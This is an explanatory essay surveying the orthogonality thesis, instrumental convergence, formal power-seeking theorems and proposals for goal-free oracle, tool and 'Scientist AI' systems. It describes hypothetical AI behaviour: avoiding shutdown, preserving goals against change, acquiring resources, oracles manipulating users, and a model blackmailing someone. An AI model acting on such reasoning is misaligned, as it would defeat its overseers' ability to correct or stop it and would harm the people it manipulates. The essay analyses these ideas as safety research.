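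### What the orthogonality thesis says

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents ...", so nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. For example, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

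The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. It doesn't imply that developers will build a sand counter, that a superintelligence's goals will be random, or that giving it a chosen goal would be easy. Bostrom separately suggests that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than humanlike values. He also thinks people could often predict a system's goals, for example from its designers' intentions or, if the system were a digital copy of a person's brain, from that person's motives.

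*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim that a given pairing of intelligence and motivation is possible, then reason as if the two had almost no relationship in practice, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the argument justifies. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more careful. It takes the thesis to mean that developers cannot count on a system to value human welfare, or anything else in particular, however skilled they make it at finding means to its ends. Read this way, the thesis only removes a reason to be confident that a capable system will have good goals.

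In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung finds some support for the thesis in how developers train AI. Reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward a designer chooses, as long as the reward isn't too rare. Systems that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely, and getting very good at this didn't lead them to play the game properly. Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether equally arbitrary rewards could produce a system that can solve a wide range of complex real-world problems.

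### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the thesis cannot do the work that people want from it. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

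Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns *general intelligence*, the kind humans have, but to a greater degree, while the orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If they are right, the argument equivocates and its conclusion does not follow. General intelligence may well include instrumental intelligence, but the thesis would still be true of only one part of what a superintelligence can do.

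Müller and Cannon then test whether either meaning of "intelligence" could work in both premises. One option is general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and someone who grew up devoted to counting sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. An intellect far better than ours in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. They conclude that it would take substantial new arguments to show that this kind of intelligence can go with any goal.

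Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero already have it to a superhuman degree, yet they threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond its 64 squares. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described a much more dangerous chess computer, which realizes that it could play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply. It might then study its opponents' psychology, or conclude that killing everyone was the safest way to win. But to have such thoughts, the computer must consider more than chess moves. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside a *frame*, the range of things an agent treats as relevant to its problem, and consider it a mark of general intelligence.

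They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and the problem of how to fight and stay alive remains roughly the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle in order to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess against a small child may realize that the point is for both to have fun, and let the child win.

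Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program and list the thoughts it could and could not have under the standard argument. The program can apparently think that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. It apparently cannot think that it is responsible for its actions, that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They consider this line arbitrary and ask why a program that can realize that bank robbery is relevant to Go can't also realize that it should reflect on its goals.

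The question is reasonable to ask about any machine that is supposed to be brilliant at everything except ethics, but the examples don't show that considering a situation more broadly changes what an agent ultimately wants. The general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war. The adult who loses to a child on purpose probably cared more about the child than about the game all along. Omohundro's computer considers a much wider range of actions than an ordinary chess program, but it still ranks them by how much they help it win. In each case only instrumental goals have changed, and the orthogonality thesis is about final goals.

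Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the standard argument. The first is to assume that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for reflection to discover. They object that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor justified this assumption. The second is to assume that a machine could see what is right without being motivated to do it. They think this assumption would need a good deal of justification and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

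Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable, purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and that this might even be a catastrophic risk. They deny only that this would be a case of superintelligence, and they acknowledge that their argument may contain a mistake. People worried about AI could reasonably respond that a catastrophe would be just as bad if a purely instrumental AI caused it.

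Müller answered critics on the forum LessWrong under the name VCM. He repeated that the paper rejects the standard argument that AI is an existential risk but does not deny the risk itself. When a reader argued that people revise only their intermediate goals, never their ultimate ones, Müller replied that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to each other. He also raised the question of whether some goal must stay fixed for an agent to judge anything at all. This admission is important because if one goal must stay fixed, reflection could never replace it.

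VCM also wrote that, on his and Cannon's interpretation, the orthogonality thesis means that an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. But Bostrom's thesis is only that an extremely intelligent agent could still have some other final goal, which doesn't restrict what the agent can think about. Dung likewise argues that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no interest in acting on them.

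### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the standard argument by claiming that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He begins with four possibilities that Müller and Cannon had raised and rejected: intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, they might be able to but not do it, they might reflect but never revise their goals, or they might revise their goals but not act on the new ones.

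Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any kind of thinking that people can. It would also act on any goal it adopted, since researchers define an AI's goals as whatever it acts to achieve. Häggström is less sure how often it would reflect on its final goals. People seem to do this more than other animals, so a more intelligent system might do it even more, but this could depend on its design.

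The remaining possibility is that a superintelligence would reflect on its goal but not revise it. Imagine one whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is how many paperclips each would produce. Suppose it expects to make a billion if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches. Switching is far worse by that standard, so it keeps the goal. It may know that it would be content after switching, but this gives it no reason to switch, because its present goal values only paperclips.

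People sometimes reason the same way. A parent who could take a pill to stop loving their child would probably refuse, even knowing they would not regret it afterwards. But people also choose to acquire new final goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

Bostrom and Häggström both allow exceptions in which an agent's current goal justifies a change of goal. In one, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and reads its code. The captor threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker agrees because this leads to more paperclips. An agent might also adopt keeping promises as a final goal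 so that others will trust it, or drop part of a complicated goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth.

Müller and Cannon could object that people revise their goals after reflection, not only when threatened. Dung suggests that people's true final goals may be more like biological drives, such as wanting to breathe, which nobody gives up through reasoning. Häggström suggests that people try out different aims in life because they don't know what they want, and that a machine with a clear goal would not have this problem. His closest human comparison for such a machine is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

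Both replies risk making the claim impossible to test. If any goal that someone gives up is deemed not to have been final, no example could show a person revising a final goal. The argument about paperclips also assumes that the agent has one well-defined goal for judging alternatives. If an agent has several conflicting goals, some of them might give it reason to change others. Bostrom acknowledges that people may revise their goals to make them less inconsistent. The argument may therefore have little bearing on today's language models, if they have no single stable goal. But they would not necessarily revise their goals in a moral direction. Bales and colleagues point out that people have threatened large parts of humanity without the kind of self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe.

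### Which thoughts a Go program can have

Häggström also answers the question about the Go program by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be "accessible". A thought is accessible in the weak sense if the program can consider whether it is true, and in the strong sense if the program can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on Müller and Cannon's list is accessible to a superintelligence in the weak sense, because people can have all of them.

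The strong sense is different, because intelligence also helps an agent avoid false beliefs. The more intelligent the program, the less likely it is to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. One thought that Müller and Cannon consider unavailable to the program is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means utility to the program, and the program cares only about winning at Go, then killing everyone has zero utility if it doesn't change how many games the program wins. Häggström concludes that the program would reject the thought because it is intelligent enough to recognize that the thought is false.

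The reply depends on defining words like "utility" and "better" by the agent's own goals, which a believer in objective moral truths would dispute. Häggström therefore tries some definitions that do not mention the agent. For example, killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments, and it might reduce the total pleasure in the world. The program could work out that both statements were true, but it would still need a reason to avoid breaking commandments or reducing pleasure, since its only goal is to win at Go.

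### If there are moral truths

Häggström admits that there is one way in which the program might come to care. It requires three claims to be true together:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any agent that discovers them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but accepts that it would defeat most of the reply. The argument that a paperclip maker would keep its goal assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of that kind, and the three claims together imply that it cannot. Häggström had earlier replied to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors that a machine which gave up paperclips for something worthier could never have had paperclips as its real goal. He now concedes that this answer was somewhat circular.

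Philosophers disagree about these claims. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, as cited by Dung, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were almost evenly divided on *moral internalism*, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them, with 41 percent leaning towards it and 45 percent against. Kant thought that better reasoning makes people both see more clearly what is right and want more strongly to do it, but Hume denied this.

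Dung argues that even if internalism were true, it would not make a superintelligence safe. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and have no wish to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor's statements are not genuine moral judgments, because genuine ones would motivate. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

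Dung's argument works against internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, but less well against the view, apparently held by Kant, that understanding morality changes what a rational being wants. That view is a claim about what intelligence causes, and its supporters would have to explain why it should be true of machines.

An AI acting on moral truths might not keep people safe either. Häggström discusses a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that supposes the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. A perfectly moral machine might then convert all the matter it could reach, including people, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure. Bostrom suggests setting aside a reserve, perhaps the size of the Milky Way, for people and other animals. Häggström thinks the possibility that the three claims are true makes an AI catastrophe less likely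 but does not rule it out. He estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the following century at roughly 10 percent.

In the forum discussion, VCM asked whether anyone could accept both moral realism and the orthogonality thesis. It seems they could. Bostrom notes that an agent might reason flawlessly about means and ends but lack the ability to grasp moral facts. Dung suggests that an agent might grasp moral facts and not care about them.

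### Intelligence that learned its values

Critics of the thesis can also avoid the debate about moral truth by arguing that the process that creates intelligence creates values along with it. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, a system that is good at one would tend to be good at the other.

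Heylighen (2026) makes a similar but broader argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which is that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both helped organisms to survive. An animal mostly notices food, danger and things it can use, so its eyes don't record a neutral picture of the world. A foul taste is both an unpleasant experience and a prediction that swallowing more will cause illness.

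Heylighen thinks any intelligence dealing with the real world needs values of this kind to determine what it can ignore. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are 30⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10⁸⁸) possible sequences of moves. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could check them all against a utility function. Language models avoid this problem by generating plausible continuations directly. They learned what is plausible from human writing, which is full of human values. Heylighen predicts that a model planning a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such models.

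The argument about search shows that an intelligent system needs some way to decide what is relevant, but not that it needs humane values. What is relevant depends on the goal, so a burglar and a fire inspector notice different things about the same house, and both can be good at what they do. Chess is a counterexample to the stronger claim that intelligence requires humane values, since AlphaZero learned which moves were worth considering by playing against itself, without absorbing any human ethics.

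Heylighen's argument about training on human writing is more persuasive, and it weakens Bostrom's 2012 suggestion that simple goals would be the easiest to build. But people write about murder and fraud as well as condemning them, and a model that can predict how a decent person would act can often predict how a swindler would act too. Heylighen also accepts that models need guardrails, meaning training to refuse harmful requests. Without them, he writes, a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. This suggests that learning from human writing makes some goals and actions more likely than others without making the bad ones impossible, so the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only what is possible, could still be true.

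### What each side has to show

Anyone who uses the standard argument has to defend its first premise for instrumental intelligence alone. They need to show that a system could become good enough at finding means, in enough different situations, to escape human control, and that this would not change its final goals. Häggström's reply supports the second claim for agents with a clear and stable goal, but does not show that developers will build such agents. The argument also needs a premise that dangerous goals are probable, because showing that nearly any goal is possible does not establish this. Bales and colleagues point out that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which will reflect human intentions and training methods.

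Critics who expect intelligence itself to make AI safe must reject the second premise. According to Dung, they need to show that a system could not have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without particular final goals. Müller and Cannon would also need to explain why reflection should lead a machine towards human ethics. When readers pressed this point, VCM replied that the paper assumes the results of reflection are "not random". That assumption is not enough, because reflection could consistently lead to results that are bad for people. Heylighen would need to show that the values a model learns from human writing remain effective as developers train it to achieve increasingly difficult results.

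Some writers reject both the view that intelligence and final goals are independent and the "diagonal" view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, a forum post from 2024, takes an intermediate position. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, accepts that almost any level of intelligence could logically be paired with almost any goal, but argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open will tend to win. Their goals would be neither making paperclips nor following human morality, so this selection would not make people safe.

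Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a picture that includes all these views. An agent may revise its final goal as it reflects, until it reaches one it no longer wants to change. Almost any goal could be such a stopping point if the orthogonality thesis is right, but there is only one if the three claims about morality are true. There might also be a moderate number, some good for people and others terrible, and which one an agent reached would depend on its initial goals. In that case, developers would need to give a system initial goals that reflection would turn into a final goal that is good for people.

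## From having a goal to seeking power

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) warns against assuming that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. These drives need not resemble hunger or fear. Omohundro gives the example of a chess computer that seeks more computing power in order to play better. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an article on Omohundro's website, adds that such a machine could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Systems may also copy themselves and spread the copies out, so that losing any one copy matters less.

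Bostrom stated the idea as a general claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same few things help with nearly all of them. Bostrom's list has five items:

- Self-preservation: an agent that no longer exists can do nothing more for its goal.
- Goal preservation: this is why the paperclip maker would refuse to switch goals.
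- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better plans.
- Better technology: it gives an agent more effective ways to act on the world.
- Resources: money, energy and materials are useful for most projects.

Bales and colleagues imagine a theorem-proving system that could spend money on research assistants or on computers to search for proofs. They also note exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to do nothing. Some critics dispute individual items on the list. Bales and colleagues cite Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not control its successor's goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

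Many later writers group the items on the list together as forms of *power*, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

### What the argument assumes

The argument that a machine will seek power has three premises:

1. The machine has a final goal.
2. It is good at choosing means to that goal.
3. In its situation, seeking power is one of the best means.

The machine therefore needs a final goal and instrumental rationality, and the remaining premise is about its circumstances. None of these premises requires the machine to understand anything in Searle's sense. Suppose that the clerk with the paper chess machine can also order supplies, and that the instructions compare the likely results of ordering with those of making a move immediately. More paper allows longer calculations, which win more games, so the instructions will at some point have the clerk order paper. If the supplier refuses,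 the same instructions might have the clerk write to another one.

It also doesn't matter whether the goal came from someone else. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle's distinction between living things, whose ends belong to their nature, and artefacts, whose ends people impose on them. An oak grows by its own nature, but wood serves as a bed only because people give it that purpose. Fourie argues that once people impose an end on an AI system, achieving it requires certain conditions, and instrumental goals follow from these. A follower of Searle could accept this and still insist that the end exists only in the minds of the system's makers and users.

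The premise about circumstances is harder to defend. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few of them try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as making the goal more likely to be achieved.

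### Two doors

A small example shows why seeking power might often be the best choice. An agent must go through one of two doors, which lock behind it. The red door leads to a single end state, A. The blue door leads to a room where the agent can choose between three others, B, C and D. Since we know nothing about what the agent values, we draw the value of each end state independently from the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the best of the four, so the best one lies behind the blue door with probability 3/4. The agent will therefore choose the blue door with that probability, even if it doesn't value having options for their own sake.

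The probability changes if we make different assumptions about the agent's values. In the table, every value within a stated range is equally likely.

| Assumption | Chance that the blue door is better |
|---|---|
| All four values are independent and come from the same distribution | 3/4 |
| As above, but B, C and D always have the same value as each other | 1/2 |
| All four values lie between 0 and 1, but using the blue door costs 0.25 | About 1/2 |
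| A's value lies between 0 and 2, the others' between 0 and 1 | 3/8 |
| The agent wants A and nothing else | 0 |

Half the time, A's value is above 1 and A is certainly the best. The other half of the time, A has the usual 1/4 chance of being best. A is therefore best with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, which leaves a 3/8 probability that it is not. If A stands for being switched off, this agent could be one whose designers only partly succeeded in making it accept being switched off.

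### Theorems about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved more general results of this kind using *Markov decision processes*, a standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning. An agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and its action at each step determines the next state or the probabilities of various next states. The *discount rate* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, represents how much the agent cares about later rewards, from hardly at all near 0 to almost as much as immediate ones near 1. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most discounted reward possible.

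Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V is the largest total discounted reward the agent can earn starting from *s*, and R is the reward for being in *s* at the start, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If every reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one reward. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards.

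These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards, so Turner and colleagues also count in a way that avoids choosing one. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. In the two-door example, 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different values to the end states put the highest value behind the blue door. They prove that, under some conditions, the action with more options is optimal for at least half of the reassignments. One condition is that the options that follow this action include a copy of the options that follow the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to at least three-quarters for a small world that resembles the two doors. That world has four places where the agent can stay for good, and one of them is a dead end that cuts it off from the rest.

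The theorems have a worrying application to shutdown, which researchers often model as a state that the agent can never leave. An agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run will avoid such a state under most reassignments, because it could end up in many other states instead. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's normal score.

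But "most" here gives every reassignment equal weight, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than arbitrary ones. The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes the paper, extends the theory to learned policies. The theorems do not show that an agent will take power away from people, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power has that effect.

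### Random desires

Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Gallow assigns each way the world could turn out a random number, which represents how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. Sia always maximizes expected utility.

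In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more acts, and if the values Sia places on results follow a bell curve, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result is worth as much as that result, which could be a lot or very little. A gamble between many results has a value closer to the average, so it is less often the best option. In Gallow's illustration, the probabilities of choosing three acts are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

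In decisions with several stages, Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires, at least in many simple cases, and a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. Sia will probably not take the first prize, because it is unlikely to be better than every later one. This is the two-door example with more end states behind the blue door.

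However, Gallow finds no bias towards survival as such. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If Sia survives a round, Sia faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so, other things being equal, random desires will make Sia more likely to play. The example is artificial, since staying alive usually preserves more choices than risking death. But it shows that a preference for further choices can conflict with self-preservation.

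Gallow also finds no bias towards resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. Even where a bias exists, it may be small. For example, someone choosing a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

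### When power-seeking is the default

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends a limited form of instrumental convergence. He also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but he does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. The agent's utilities only have to meet three conditions: every way of reassigning them among the outcomes is equally likely, no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

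If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If an option expands the range of lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. This gives some support to the claim about survival. Death leaves an agent with only one lottery, whatever happens without it. If the agent survives, it can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and others by acting.

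Tarsney and Gallow seem to disagree about survival largely because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney treats being dead and being alive but idle as leading to the same outcomes. Gallow allows Sia to care about the difference, so doing nothing is no longer equivalent to dying, and survival loses its automatic advantage. Tarsney's description fits better if a machine values only the number of paperclips in the world, since such a machine doesn't care whether it is around to see them. Gallow's fits better if the machine has preferences about its own existence or actions.

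Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one terrible outcome and 1 to the rest prefers to rule out the terrible one, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one wonderful outcome and 0 to the rest prefers to make the wonderful one more likely, for an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we cannot predict the choice.

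The problem mostly disappears for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer it to most alternatives, and might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. Almost-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting such power. It may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world like today's, where pursuing power is risky and can rule out other good things, like a quiet private life.

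An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. If a group of friends would accept any pizza topping that any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the topping. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't stop it.

Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, but notes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

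### Capability, planning and awareness

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that meet three conditions, and it does not rely on utility functions or random goals.

| Condition | What it requires | Cognitive, or about goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power today, such as science, hacking or persuasion | Cognitive |
| Agentic planning | Making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world | Both |
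| Strategic awareness | Having a model good enough to predict the effects of gaining and keeping power, and planning with it | Mainly cognitive |

Only agentic planning requires the system to have objectives of its own. A system might answer questions as accurately as an expert about what would happen if people tried to switch it off, yet never use the answers to choose an action. It would have the knowledge that strategic awareness requires, but it would not be planning. AlphaGo plans, but only about the board, so it lacks that knowledge.

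Under Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence, we should expect a system to seek power by default if it meets all three conditions and plans in pursuit of problematic objectives. Carlsmith calls this an empirical claim, so there could be exceptions. For example, a system that runs an electrical grid might, during certain storms, send electricity only to town A when it should also supply town B. This could do serious harm, but the system might never consider hacking into more computers or resisting the operators who try to correct it, perhaps because its training discouraged such plans. Carlsmith thinks it could be difficult to build a system that knows power would help it and consistently ignores this, but does not rule it out.

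Some evidence comes from simple systems. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps, which the hiders locked in place to keep the seekers out. This shows that agents can learn to acquire resources without being directly rewarded for it. It is weaker evidence about systems whose developers actively train them not to acquire resources, because OpenAI's researchers were not trying to discourage this behavior.

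People are another test case, and most do not spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people would devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. More capable systems may find more kinds of power this easy to get.

### Short-sighted and inconsistent systems

Power usually takes time to acquire and brings its benefits later, so a capable system that cares only about the near future has less reason to seek it. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent with a discount rate of 0 considers only the next state. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to choose either of two next states, even when one leads to more options later.

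Suppose a system earns one point a day, but could spend ten days acquiring more computers, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn two points a day forever. If it values each day's points at γ times the previous day's, the computers are worth getting when 2γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which means γ must be above about 0.93. A system that discounts points by 5 percent a day would get the computers, while one that discounts them by 10 percent would not. But if a more capable system could get the computers in one day, γ would only have to be above 0.5. Short-sightedness that makes a weak system safe may therefore fail to restrain a stronger one.

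Carlsmith similarly notes that an extremely capable system can do a lot of harm even in a short time. He also doubts that developers will stick to short-sighted systems. People want to automate long-term work such as running companies, and training a system on tasks with many steps may give it long-term objectives even if no one intends it.

Inconsistent preferences cause a different problem for the argument. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has no favorite among the three, so it makes no sense to ask which door its favorite is behind. Gallow's and Tarsney's results do not apply to this agent, because it does not maximize expected utility. Some writers expect training to remove such inconsistencies, since an agent that would pay a little for each swap could end up with its original option and less money. Tarsney is skeptical of this argument. Omohundro thought that self-improving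 systems would come to represent their goals as consistent utility functions.

Carlsmith's version does not require this kind of consistency, or even stable objectives. A couple who argue constantly about how to spend their money may both want a higher income. Similarly, a system whose final goal changes with every task might seek money or computing power each time, since they help with most tasks. If it keeps what it gets, its power could grow from one task to the next.

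A system that abandons its plans halfway, or undoes its own earlier work, is less likely to accumulate power, however well it performs each step. It could still do harm with whatever access people have given it, but they would have a better chance of noticing and stopping it, because it would not keep working against their efforts.

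## Systems that know but do not act

The argument that capable machines will seek power begins with a final goal, so it does not apply to a machine that has none, however much the machine knows. Weather models already fit this description, but they cover only one subject. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that language models represent the world but may lack stable desires, which suggests that much broader knowledge could also come without goals. Since the early 2010s, several researchers have proposed building such systems on purpose. People could consult them about medicine, engineering or the risks of other AI systems without worrying that they were pursuing goals of their own.

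### Oracles, tools and services

An *oracle* is an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control one and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. One difficulty is that answers affect the world through the people who read them, so an oracle with a goal could pursue it by choosing what to answer. Cutting off its internet connection would not stop it from influencing the people in the room. Bostrom later warned in *Superintelligence* that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Users can quickly check some answers, such as the factors of a large number, but not others, such as a twenty-year economic plan.

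Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this picture wrongly assumed that the machine would want something. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces his argument, which was part of a critique of the organization that later became MIRI. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and tricking anyone would not benefit the software.

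Karnofsky called such a system a *tool*. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximize some quantity, but a tool shows the calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. He thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in most or all modern software. A tool could be as intelligent as an agent, and describing it as wanting something would be a category error.

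The argument works well for Google Maps, because its designers chose its scoring method and can inspect it. It is weaker for a system that finds complicated plans by methods nobody fully understands, because the system's summary of a plan may leave out a drawback that matters to the user. The best plan may also require turning the tool into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when a user asks how to make the best use of their resources, the AI itself is an unusually powerful one, so the tool could recommend putting itself in charge even if it has no desire for control.

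In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outperform tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, and better whenever acting helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful. Even if agents are more capable, tools could still be worth having, since a slightly less capable system might be much safer.

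In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services rather than one mind. Some would translate or design things, and others would develop new services. Agents would be one product among many, and progress would not depend on them. A translation service might need to know a great deal about the world, but its only task would be to translate. Drexler supported this view with the orthogonality thesis, which implies that high intelligence can serve a small, limited goal. A system with such a goal has less reason to seek power.

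Drexler also distinguished two ways of training an AI adviser. Suppose an adviser predicts how several investments will perform. If training rewards it for how much money the client ends up with, it may learn to pressure the client into the choice it rates highest. If training rewards only good predictions about whichever investment the client chooses, it gains nothing by pressuring the client. Drexler warned that AI services could still help people build dangerous agents or do harm directly, and that competition might favor systems whose advice was appealing rather than good.

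### How the Scientist AI would work

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal of this kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their *Scientist AI* would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. They think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, meaning ways to act. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goal-directedness, and limits the system's actions to giving probabilities.

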